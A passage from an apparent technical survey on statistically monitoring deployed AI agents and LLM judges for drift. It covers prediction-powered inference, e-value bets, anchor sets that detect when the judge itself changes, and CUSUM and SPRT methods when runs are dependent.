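The monitor did well on four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, even though the error-predicting models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. It caught 83% of the changes that the same test would have caught with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly in place of the true ones caught 67%, with 41% false alarms. This supports the method's premise that a model can be bad at predicting the size of errors and still good at picking out the largest ones. Natural changes were harder to detect. When classifiers trained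 on one US state's 2014 census data were applied to other states and years, the monitor found 48% of the harmful changes, with about 2% false alarms.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the monitored model's own uncertainty as the flag, which avoids training a second model. The uncertainty doesn't have to be calibrated, but it must rank wrong answers above right ones. Their assumption is also weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because it allows wrong flags to become more common as long as missed errors offset the increase. In the running example, the judge misses failures in 1% of all runs, so the share of wrongly flagged runs could rise from 4.75% to 5.75% without invalidating the bound. The long transcripts raise that share to about 8.5%, which is above the limit.

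The experiments used image classifiers that keep adjusting to new data after launch. With severe noise in the images, the alarm went off within 25 steps. It did not go off on unchanged images, or on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but remained within the limit. It also detected a classifier that had collapsed to giving the same answer for every image. But for a classifier that didn't adjust, severe noise violated the assumption throughout. With methods that adjust only a classifier's last layer, the bound was so loose that the alarm failed until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with a different signal.

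They note that checking the assumption requires labels from the live stream, which the team doesn't have. An agent's run of many steps also has no single class probability, so the team would need some other uncertainty score. Label-free monitors are therefore most useful as early warnings that prompt a team to label some runs.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A few human labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them with many labels from a model. Suppose people label a random 100 of the day's runs, and the judge grades all 1,000. Let H be the failure rate that people find in the 100 runs, J₁₀₀ the judge's failure rate on the same runs, and J₉₀₀ its failure rate on the rest. The estimate is

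H + η(J₉₀₀ − J₁₀₀),

where η is the weight on the judge. With η = 1, this is the judge's rate on the 900 runs, corrected by the average difference between people and judge on the other 100. With η = 0, it uses the human labels alone.

The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight. Because the 100 runs are a random sample, the judge's failure rate is on average the same in both groups, however bad the judge is, so the term in brackets averages zero. The term reduces noise. For example, if people find 10 failures in the sample, and the judge marks 15% of the sample as failures but only 12.5% of the other runs, the sample probably contains more failures than usual, so the term lowers the estimate. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 10% + 0.4 × (12.5% − 15%), or 9%.

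An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, calculates the failure rate from the measured rate and the judge's error rates. Solving the formula at the start of this section gives p = (measured rate − 0.05)/0.75. In practice the team has to estimate both error rates from human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. For pass/fail labels in large samples, no well-behaved estimator is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Applying these variance formulas to the running example at a 5% failure rate gives the following results.

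| Daily estimate | Systematic error, in points | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on all 1,000 runs, uncorrected | 3.75 | 0.9 |
| 100 human labels alone | 0 | 2.2 |
| Judge with Rogan and Gladen's correction | about 0 | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight (0.40) | 0 | 1.8 |

With this judge, two of the three corrected estimates are worse than the estimate from the human labels alone. The best weight makes the 100 human labels as informative as about 143. The gain from the judge's 900 extra verdicts is modest because the judge is often wrong about rare failures.

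Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Rogan and Gladen's correction. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. When failures are rare, their condition requires a very accurate judge. At a 5% failure rate, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time on both failures and successes.

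They still prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction because it can stay accurate when the failure rate drifts. If the human labels date from launch, prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 keeps subtracting the launch-time difference of 3.75 points. After the failure rate doubles, it turns the measured 12.5% into 8.75% instead of the correct 10%. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives 10% because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but it fails if new inputs change them. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) relies on the same kind of assumption. It detects changes without true labels when the mix of classes changes but the appearance of each class does not. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates the judge's true and false positive rates on a small labeled set, then builds a test that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates.

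Fresh human labels remove the need to choose between these assumptions. If people label a random sample of each day's runs, prediction-powered inference stays correct on average even if the agent's failure rate, the inputs or the judge's accuracy changes. Keeping a monitor valid when the team checks it every day takes a further step.

### A prediction-powered monitor

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take that step by putting prediction-powered estimates into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step t, the monitor receives a few runs with true labels and a larger number with model labels only, and computes the estimate R̂ₜ = H + η(J_unlabeled − J_labeled). It averages these estimates over all steps so far to track the running risk, and subtracts a margin:

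Lₜ = (R̂₁ + … + R̂ₜ)/t − wₜ.

The margin wₜ depends on how far each estimate is from the average of the earlier ones, so steadier estimates give a tighter bound. The alarm rule is the same as in the original test.

The weight that minimises the variance is

η = Cov(true loss, model-labeled loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(model-labeled loss)],

where n and N are the numbers of runs with and without true labels in each step. A model whose labels have nothing to do with the truth gets a weight near zero. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight from the previous 60 steps and never from the current one.

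The proof depends on setting the weight from past data alone. The model's average loss is then the same on the current labeled and unlabeled runs, so the two terms cancel and the estimate is right on average. If the current labels could influence the weight, the terms might not cancel. With the weight fixed this way, the sequence of estimates meets the conditions of an existing confidence bound that holds at all times at once, so the original test's limit on false alarms still applies. The proof assumes nothing about the labeling model's accuracy, but it requires a random sample of true labels at each step.

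The main experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step supplied one true label and 15 model labels. From step 200, the stream included harder questions, which a larger model had also answered wrongly. The running risk passed its limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the same test using only true labels raised one at about step 530.

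A comparison of five labelling models shows how the alarm depends on their quality.

| Labelling model | Alarm with a fixed weight of 1, step | Alarm with an adaptive weight, step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Counted from the moment the risk passed its limit, the alarm came 30 steps earlier out of 250 in the main comparison, and 80 steps earlier with the best labelling model. With 16 runs per step and 1,000 runs a day, 30 steps would save about half a day out of four. In a separate test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed its limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 with true labels alone. The label-free method by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during that test. When the labelling model was poor, a fixed weight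 could make the monitor slower than one with true labels alone, while the adaptive weight kept it about as fast.

The gain is modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible estimates. A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, but a prediction-powered estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, and the bound has to allow for these extremes. In the running example with one human label and 15 judge labels per step, an alarm limit of 6% and an agent that already fails 10% of the time, the judge labels reduce the variance of each estimate by 43% at the best weight. Yet with each bound tuned to this change, Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula gives a delay of 209 steps instead of 233, which is only 10% shorter.

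The false-alarm level was also high. The default allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, with 20% for the live bound and 5% for the bound on the normal error rate. According to the same formula, reducing the live part to 4% would double the delay. The experiment was also simpler than monitoring an agent because the true labels were benchmark answers, which were available immediately. If customer outcomes took a week to arrive, the correction would also be a week late.

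The Python library glide implements a prediction-powered monitor. Its *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates 100 conversations a week. A judge grades all of them, and 20 also have human labels. The judge overstates the rate of hallucinations (invented facts) by ten percentage points. While the true rate stayed at 28%, below the limit of 30%, computing a new confidence interval each week caused false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. The prediction-powered monitor, set to a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, raised none.

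In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and the monitor raised its alarm in week 38. The tutorial presents this as a trustworthy detection after some delay, but the weekly rate had passed the limit in week 18 and was about 55% by the time of the alarm. Much of this delay came from using the running risk, which still included the good early weeks.

### Bets settled by the judge

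Prediction-powered inference also works with bets, which can restart at every run and so avoid the drag of old data. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, settle each bet at once with a model's label and correct it if a true label follows. Let e(judge) be the factor by which the bettor's wealth would change if the judge's verdict were right, e(human) the factor according to a human label, and π the chance that a person labels the run. The wealth is multiplied by

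e(judge) + [e(human) − e(judge)]/π

if a person labels the run, and by e(judge) otherwise. Dividing by π is inverse-probability weighting again, so the expected factor is the same as if every run had a human label, and the result is an e-process whenever the original bet gives one.

The factor must never be negative, so people must label some minimum share of runs. If the original bet multiplies the wealth by at least a and at most b, π must be at least 1 − a/b. In the running example, a failure doubles the wealth and a success multiplies it by 0.947, so people would have to label at least 53% of runs. For people to label only 10%, the bets must be about a tenth as large, so that a failure adds about 10% to the wealth and a success subtracts about 0.5%.

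Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts the type of forest in an area, with true labels for about 0.5% of the data. As they corrupted more and more of the labels to imitate drift, the prediction-powered bets detected the rise in errors much sooner than bets that used only the true labels. Treating the model's labels as true raised an alarm even earlier, but this was a false alarm, with apparently strong evidence, because the error rate had not yet passed its limit.

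They then introduced a sudden change and used a detector that starts a new confidence sequence at every time step. The detector located the change accurately with prediction-powered e-values but found nothing with the true labels alone. Any method that needs only valid e-values, including an e-detector, can use these e-values in the same way.

How much the judge helps depends on how the bettor uses its verdicts. In the running example, before the change, a run has a 46% chance of being a real failure if the judge fails it and a 1.1% chance if the judge passes it. Settling the bet with these probabilities instead of a plain pass or fail makes the later corrections smaller. The table gives first-order delays at a threshold of 10,000.

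| Labels used | Delay after a rise to 10%, in days |
|---|---|
| Judge on every run, with constant accuracy | 1.2 |
| Human labels on 10% of runs, weighted | 4.7 |
| The same human labels and the judge's plain verdicts | 6.1 |
| The same human labels and the judge's verdicts as probabilities | 3.3 |

Using the judge alone detects a rise in failures fastest, as long as the judge's accuracy stays constant. If the judge labels all the new failures the same way it labels successes, its measured failure rate doesn't change, and a monitor based on that rate can't detect the rise. The bet that combines human labels with the judge's probabilities still detects the rise in about 4.4 days.

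## When the judge itself changes

The fastest monitor in the previous section relied on the judge's verdicts, and it works only while the judge's error rates stay constant. Those rates can change when a provider updates the model behind the judge or when an engineer edits the grading instructions. If the judge in the running example starts failing 9% of successful runs instead of 5%, the agent's failure rate appears to have doubled, as it did with the confusing long transcripts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

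### How much a new version changes the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges grade the same 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same provider, and the two models' average scores differed in every pair.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
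| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | −71 |

A team can't predict whether a newer judge will be stricter or more lenient. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model. But they mostly tested the judges on picking the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes uniformly stricter can still prefer the same answer. If the same judge gives pass/fail verdicts, it may fail answers it used to pass.

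Replacing the judge can also shift scores in ways that an average hides. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of older and newer open-weight models as graders of research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient throughout. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the two effects partly cancelled in the average. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific criticisms of each one. Its scores no longer depended much on quality, so a monitor that used them would show little change even if the agent's work got worse.

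### Regrading a fixed set of anchors

A team can separate the two explanations by having the current judge repeatedly grade an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of saved items with human labels. Because the items and labels stay the same, neither a worse agent nor a change in users' requests can affect the results. If the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels changes, the judge has changed. "Judge" here includes the model, its instructions and the software that reads its answers.

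For an agent, this argument requires saving everything the judge looks at. If the judge checks a flight booking in a live database and someone later deletes the booking, the verdict on that anchor changes even though the judge hasn't changed.

A single changed verdict is weak evidence that the judge has changed, because judges are inconsistent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice as a judge of the same 500 pairs of answers, with a fixed model version and temperature zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the pairs, but the total score moved by only about one point. Anchor monitoring therefore has to track the average score across the anchor set.

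The mix of anchors also affects how many regradings the team needs to detect a change. Suppose the judge's sensitivity to failures in the running example falls from 80% to 60%. Detecting this drop takes about 88 regradings of failed runs, by the first-order formula with a threshold of 10,000. If the anchors mirror the agent's traffic, one in twenty is a failed run, so the team needs about 1,760 regradings in all, compared with about 176 if half the anchors are failed runs.

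### Two monitors and a waiting window

An experiment published in June 2026 combined an anchor set with a monitor of the system's quality. The procedure has four parts:

1. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every item.
2. A strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of items. Prediction-powered e-values combine the two sets of scores into evidence that quality has fallen.
3. After every fifth item, the strong judge regrades one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. A separate set of e-processes collects evidence that this judge has changed.
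4. If the quality monitor raises an alarm, the procedure waits for a fixed number of further items. If the anchors also raise an alarm by then, or have already done so, the verdict is "judge". If they stay quiet, it is "system".

The anchor bets work as follows. Let g be the gap between the judge's score and the human label, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g₀ be the average gap over all anchors at launch. Each regrading multiplies the bettor's wealth by

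1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, set from earlier regradings. While the judge is unchanged, g averages g₀ and the factor averages 1, so the wealth is an e-process. A stricter judge gives lower scores, which makes g smaller and the wealth grow. A second bettor, with the sign reversed, bets on leniency. One of the datasets has scores for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there are ten bettors, and an alarm comes when any of them turns $1 into $100. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an unchanged judge ever sets off the anchor alarm is then at most 10%. This limit holds however much the monitored system gets worse.

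The guarantee limits how often the procedure attributes drift to a judge that hasn't changed, but not how often it attributes drift to a system that hasn't changed. A stricter judge also lowers the scores in the quality monitor, which may raise its alarm first. If the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the waiting window, the procedure wrongly attributes the drift to the system. The anchors must therefore provide enough evidence to trigger their alarm within that window.

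In the running example, the anchor alarm can easily come after the main monitor's. When the judge begins to fail 9% of successes instead of 5%, the main monitor takes about 1,170 runs to raise an alarm. Detecting the same change on successful anchors takes about 670 regradings, or about 3,350 runs if the team regrades one anchor for every five runs. The team would then blame the agent unless it waited more than two days after the first alarm. With one regrading per run, the anchor alarm would typically come first.

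### How often the verdict was right

The experiment used 1,498 AI-written answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, all rated by humans. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after item 300. The experiment ran each condition 60 times.

The first test used a real model change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made the strong judge slightly more lenient. Most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure reported a changed judge in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. A separate comparison counts 58 detections for answers, which is consistent with two alarms having come before the change. The procedure never attributed the change to the system, but this was an easy test of attribution because the quality monitor checked only for falling scores, and a more lenient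 judge raises them.

The typical delay was about 500 items for answers and 555 for summaries, or roughly 100 and 110 regradings. With a smaller set of 50 anchors and one regrading every 20 items, the procedure detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. Only 45 regradings took place after the change at that rate, so the slower regrading probably mattered more than the smaller set.

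Sunkavalli needed fewer anchors. Regrading 20 essays with the old and new versions of the judge caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. The test compares each essay's new score with its old one, which removes the differences between essays. It also runs only once, after a known update, so it needs no correction for repeated checking.

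A stricter judge is a harder test of attribution because it lowers the scores in both monitors. The stricter judge was the same model, told to penalise every flaw and to choose the lower score when in doubt. An artificial drop of 0.25 in all scores was also tested. The table pools 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the system also got worse. "Judge" counts as the right verdict in both cases, because a changed judge's scores can't show whether the system has also changed.

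| Change to the judge | Anchors and regrading | Waiting window, in items | Right verdicts, answers | Right verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | 200, every 5 items | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions | 200, every 5 items | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Artificial drop | 200, every 5 items | 50 | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Artificial drop | 50, every 20 items | 50 | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

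All the wrong verdicts attributed the change to the system. With too few regradings, the procedure still detected a change, but it pointed engineers to the wrong cause in most streams. The stricter instructions lowered the scores of summaries more than those of answers, so the anchors revealed the change sooner and the verdicts were more accurate.

A longer waiting window mainly delays the verdict, and it requires a little more grading of anchors. Extending it from 50 to 300 items left the number of correct "system" verdicts unchanged, at 41 of 60 for answers and 56 of 60 for summaries. At 1,000 runs a day, a window of 300 runs lasts about seven hours. If the agent really has started to fail 10% of the time, it will produce about 15 additional failures in that time. A team could start investigating at the first alarm and use the window only to decide whether to roll back the agent.

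### Comparison with simpler detectors

The experiment also ran two conventional detectors on the same anchor scores. The first, a rolling z-test, compares the average of recent scores with the baseline after every regrading, at the 5% level each time. The second, the Page–Hinkley detector, is a relative of CUSUM. It adds up deviations from the baseline, minus a small allowance at each step, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point.

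Each cell gives the result for answers first and for summaries second.

| Detector | False alarms in unchanged streams | New model version detected | Stricter instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-processes | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test fails because it is run 240 times in each stream with no correction for repeated testing. Its detection rates are also misleading. It raised an alarm in every stream with a changed judge, but the rates don't count streams in which the alarm came before the change.

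Moustakides' theorem that CUSUM is optimal assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, so the Page–Hinkley result does not contradict it. The experiment used 60 unchanged streams to set the detector's alarm threshold so that it would give false alarms in 10% of streams. The description of the experiment does not mention tuning the allowance to the size of the judge's shift. If the allowance is larger than the actual shift, the sum keeps falling back, as in a CUSUM designed for too large a rise. The e-processes instead adjusted their bets to the gaps they had already observed.

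The experiment also used a different criterion from the theorem. It counted detections within the 900 items after the change, while the theorem concerns worst-case delay at an equal ARL. The comparison therefore supports adaptive bets when nobody knows how a judge will change, but it doesn't show that they would beat a CUSUM designed for the right shift.

A detector calibrated on simulated or saved streams may have a different false-alarm rate on new ones. In a related test on the cheap judge's scores, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector calibrated to raise false alarms in about 10% of streams raised them in 27% of new streams that contained no change.

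### Cost and local regressions

A call to the strong judge cost eight times as much as a call to the cheap one. Using the cheap judge on every item and the strong judge on 30% of items, with one anchor for every five items, cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge on everything. A waiting window of 300 items raised this to about 70%. A minimal version, with few strong-judge scores and one anchor for every 20 items, cost 21% as much but missed most drops in quality. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels for the anchors.

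Much of the benefit of paying for strong-judge scores was in detecting regressions confined to one topic. The experiment made creative writing worse by replacing answers on that topic with ones that the strong judge rated poorly and the cheap judge rated well. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the milder version of this regression in every stream, even when 30% of items had strong scores. Separate monitors for each topic caught it in about half the streams when 20% of items had strong scores and in nearly three quarters when 30% did. This agrees with the earlier calculations for slices.

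The experiment also tested a policy that requested more strong scores as evidence of a problem grew, much as DE-CuSum does with labels. For the milder regression, this policy cost 28% as much as full strong grading and caught about as many cases as a fixed 20% sample, which cost 33% as much.

### What a quiet anchor set leaves open

All the data were single answers and summaries, not multi-step agent runs. The regressions were mostly artificial. The milder one drew from only 21 answers, and the severe one repeated a single answer. Real regressions are likely to be more varied.

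The streams were short, equal to little more than a day of the agent's traffic, and the change came early. The size of each anchor bet depends on the average of all earlier gaps, so a change after months of normal operation would probably take longer to detect. An e-detector would avoid this delay, but it guarantees only a minimum ARL.

The experiment also replayed each judge's saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Yorke's results show that a live judge can score the same anchor differently each time, so the baseline gap is an estimate. In an extreme case where every successful run has the same 5% chance of a wrong verdict on each pass, one pass over 200 successful anchors gives a baseline with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and ten passes reduce it to 0.5.

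The verdict "system" means only that the judge hasn't detectably changed on the anchors. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that a fixed judge can lose agreement with people because the cases it grades have changed. In the earlier example of long requests that confuse the judge, scores on the fixed anchors would not shift, so the procedure would wrongly report a change in the agent, which works as well as before.

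A change in the judge can also look larger or smaller on the anchors than on other items. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on a wider set of proposals. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. Correcting all scores by the shift seen on the anchors could therefore introduce a new error.

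Zhang and Yang's recommendation depends on how the judge has changed. If the new judge has only shifted the scale, the team can recalibrate it. If it ranks items differently, the team should regrade the old items or keep the old judge. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* advises against pooling scores from different judge versions at all. In a small test in that paper, the same eight saved outputs averaged 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three versions of a judge.

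Recalibrating a pass/fail monitor means estimating a new baseline and restarting the monitor. Pinning the judge's version lets a team choose when to do this, and running the old and new versions side by side for a while shows how they differ. But the old version may not remain available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study, when the provider classified it as a legacy model.

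### Weekly human checks at Netflix

Fresh human labels cover the case that fixed anchors miss. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the judges that approve short messages explaining why a show was recommended. Every week, people relabel about 300 of these messages, with extra weight on new titles. At least three raters review each message, and the majority verdict counts as correct.

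Kong and colleagues compare the judge with human raters instead of holding it to a fixed standard. They score each rater and the judge against the majority verdict, and an alert follows if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The measures include the share of bad messages the judge rejects and how often its reasons match people's. When a week's messages are hard to judge, the raters disagree more, so the standard for the judge becomes more lenient.

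With only three raters, however, the standard can depend heavily on one person. If the raters agree with the majority on 97%, 95% and 90% of messages, the judge needs about 87%, but if they score 97%, 93% and 80%, it needs only about 72%, so a careless rater could hide a decline in the judge. The rule also treats each week separately and has no stated false-alarm rate, so a slow decline could continue for some time without an alert.

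No alert occurred in a five-week test with tens of millions of users. This is weak evidence about whether the method can detect drift, since there may have been none. The reviewers did find problems that the agreement measures missed, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both raters and judges. A team that does this also has to relabel its anchors, because the existing human labels reflect the old standard. The June 2026 experiment assumed that the standard stayed fixed.

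Human checks can also show that a stable judge was never good enough. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that grade whole conversations between customers and business agents. Luo and Gao score a judge by the share of real failures it catches minus the share of good conversations it wrongly fails. The judge in the running example scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so a five-point rise in the true failure rate raises the measured rate by 3.75 points.

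One set of judges at Meta had been in use for more than a year when auditors first measured it this way. For failures caused by the agent's own limitations, the result was −0.022, no better than chance. With such a judge, the measured failure rate would barely move if the true rate doubled, and comparing the anchors only with their launch baseline would not reveal the problem. After repeated audits and revisions, the figure reached 0.55. Reviewers give their first verdict without seeing the judge's, and a more reliable reviewer settles disagreements. These reviews led to corrections of some human labels as well as the judges, so when a judge disagrees with an anchor's label, the label may be wrong.

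## Experiments with agents: dependent runs, moving baselines and alarms within a run

Most of the calculations of delays and false-alarm rates so far assume that runs fail independently and that a healthy agent's failure rate stays constant. Deployed agents often violate both assumptions.

### Runs that fail together

Runs affected by the same fault tend to fail together. If a payment tool goes down, every refund fails until someone repairs the tool, and a coding agent that can't build a repository will fail on most tasks there. In *Taxi*, a report on software for analysing agents' logs, Dar (2026) notes that one unnecessary step can recur in thousands of separate runs.

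Suppose the agent's 1,000 daily runs come in groups of ten, and the runs in each group either all succeed or all fail. Each group has a 5% chance of failing, so the overall failure rate is still 5%. The team uses the CUSUM chart from the theory section, which adds 13 points for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and signals an alarm at 95. For independent runs, its ARL is about 10,500, or one false alarm about every ten days. With grouped runs, a single failed group takes the total from zero past 95 by its eighth run. One group in twenty fails, so the ARL drops to about 200 runs, or about five false alarms a day.

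The chart overstates the evidence because it treats the ten failures as independent. It multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 for each failure, which gives 1,024, but the whole group is only as much evidence of a rise in the failure rate as a single failure, so the ratio should be 2.

An e-process doesn't solve this, because its guarantee requires each run to have at most a 5% chance of failing given the earlier runs, and after the first failure in a group the next nine runs are certain to fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an extreme example. A test is supposed to certify an agent only if it succeeds more than half the time, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong certificate. If a single coin toss decides all the outcomes, the test wrongly certifies the agent half the time, because eight successes in a row multiply the bettor's wealth by about 26, above the required 20.

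Dependence between real runs is usually weaker. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs in a group are independent and 1 if they always share an outcome. In coding sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same repository, although for measures of the agents' plans and reports rather than for failures. With m runs per group, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

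1 + (m − 1)ρ,

known as the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. In groups of ten, 1,000 runs would then be worth about 530 independent ones.

The design effect can greatly understate how much dependence between runs increases false alarms. Suppose runs come in groups of ten. In nine groups out of ten the runs are independent, and in the other group they all share one outcome. The correlation between runs in a group is then 0.1, and the design effect is only 1.9. But all ten runs fail together in about one group in 200, and each such group sets off the alarm. The ARL is therefore at most 2,000 runs, less than a fifth of the intended value.

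The simplest remedy is to count each group as one observation. In the first example, the chart then has an ARL of 10,500 groups, or 105 days, and detects a rise to 10% in about two days. If the team lowers the threshold to allow a false alarm every ten days, detection takes about one day, compared with five hours for independent runs. The extra delay is unavoidable because each day's 1,000 runs contain only 100 independent outcomes. If runs in the same group sometimes have different outcomes, the team can use the group's share of failures as a graded score in an e-detector.

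Xie suggests defining drift in such streams more generally, as a change in the distribution of each score given the scores before it. In the ten-run example, the first run in each group perfectly predicts the other nine, so only the first adds evidence, which again leaves one observation per group.

Repeated tests of an agent can also be less independent than they look. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), three supposedly separate runs of one condition gave identical responses when the sampling temperature, which controls random variation, was zero, so together they provided no more information than a single run.

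When a team can't tell in advance which runs belong together, because an outage affects whatever is running, it can set the threshold by resampling blocks of consecutive runs from a normal period. A program joins randomly chosen blocks into many long artificial streams, runs the CUSUM on them and calculates the average time to an alarm. If the average is too short, the program raises the threshold and tries again. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses this method for sunspot counts, which also depend on recent values. In the ten-run example, resampling would raise the threshold from 95 to about 550 to restore the ARL of 10,500 runs. Detection would then take about a day, as it does when each group counts once.

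Resampling blocks of observations avoids the need to model the dependence. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) compared this approach with a parametric adjustment that fits a time-series model and monitors the residuals. The residuals were still somewhat dependent, so the parametric thresholds were less accurate than those from resampling blocks of 50 observations. Longer blocks gave even more accurate thresholds because they require fewer cuts, each of which breaks up some of the dependence.

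The calibration data also have to include routine failures. If a tool typically fails for an hour once a month, two weeks of data may contain no such outage, and the threshold set by resampling those data will be too low.

### Updates with a known date

CUSUM allows for a change at any run, but a team that ships a new version knows when the change will come and only needs to find out whether the new version is worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after changes, does this with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

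The SPRT adds up the same log likelihood ratios as CUSUM, but it doesn't reset the total to zero, and it has two boundaries:

- reject the new version when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α)
- accept it when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the allowed chance of rejecting a good version, and β is the allowed chance of accepting a bad one. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. In the running example, a failure adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.054, so the test would reject the new version after five failures in a row and accept it after 42 successes in a row.

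The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average change per run. This gives about 120 runs if the failure rate is still 5% and 115 if it is 10%. A fixed-size test with the same error probabilities needs about 220 runs. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, no test with these error probabilities has a lower average length at either rate. If a team sends a tenth of its traffic to the new version and gets labels immediately, the test takes a little over a day, during which a bad version fails about 12 times.

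Bhardwaj evaluated AgentAssay in 7,605 trials across five models and three kinds of task, and reports that the SPRT reduced the number of trials by 78%, compared with roughly half in the running example. Large savings are possible when an agent is much better than the standard it has to meet. For example, a test of a 90% pass rate against 80%, with the same error probabilities as above, accepts an agent after 20 straight passes. Savings are smaller when an agent's true pass rate is exactly 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 trials in both cases, although the paper's own example gives only 34 for the 80% agent.

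The test described so far treats the old failure rate as known. A team that has only a rough estimate can instead run both versions on the same tasks and count only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, the new one should fail about half of these tasks. If the old version fails 5% of all tasks and the new one 10%, independently of each other, the new one should fail about 68% of them. An SPRT between 50% and 68% requires running both versions on about 260 tasks on average when the new version is worse and 310 when it is not. The paired test takes many more runs than the earlier one, but it needs no baseline. It is also less sensitive to shared causes, because a task that both versions fail due to a broken tool is not counted.

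The new failure rate is rarely known in advance either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that the SPRT for pass/fail results is an e-process with a constant bet, and that the bet should match the expected rate. A badly chosen bet slows the test but doesn't weaken its protection against false verdicts. In one of the paper's simulations, the average time to a verdict ranged from 15 runs with a good bet to 404 with a poor one.

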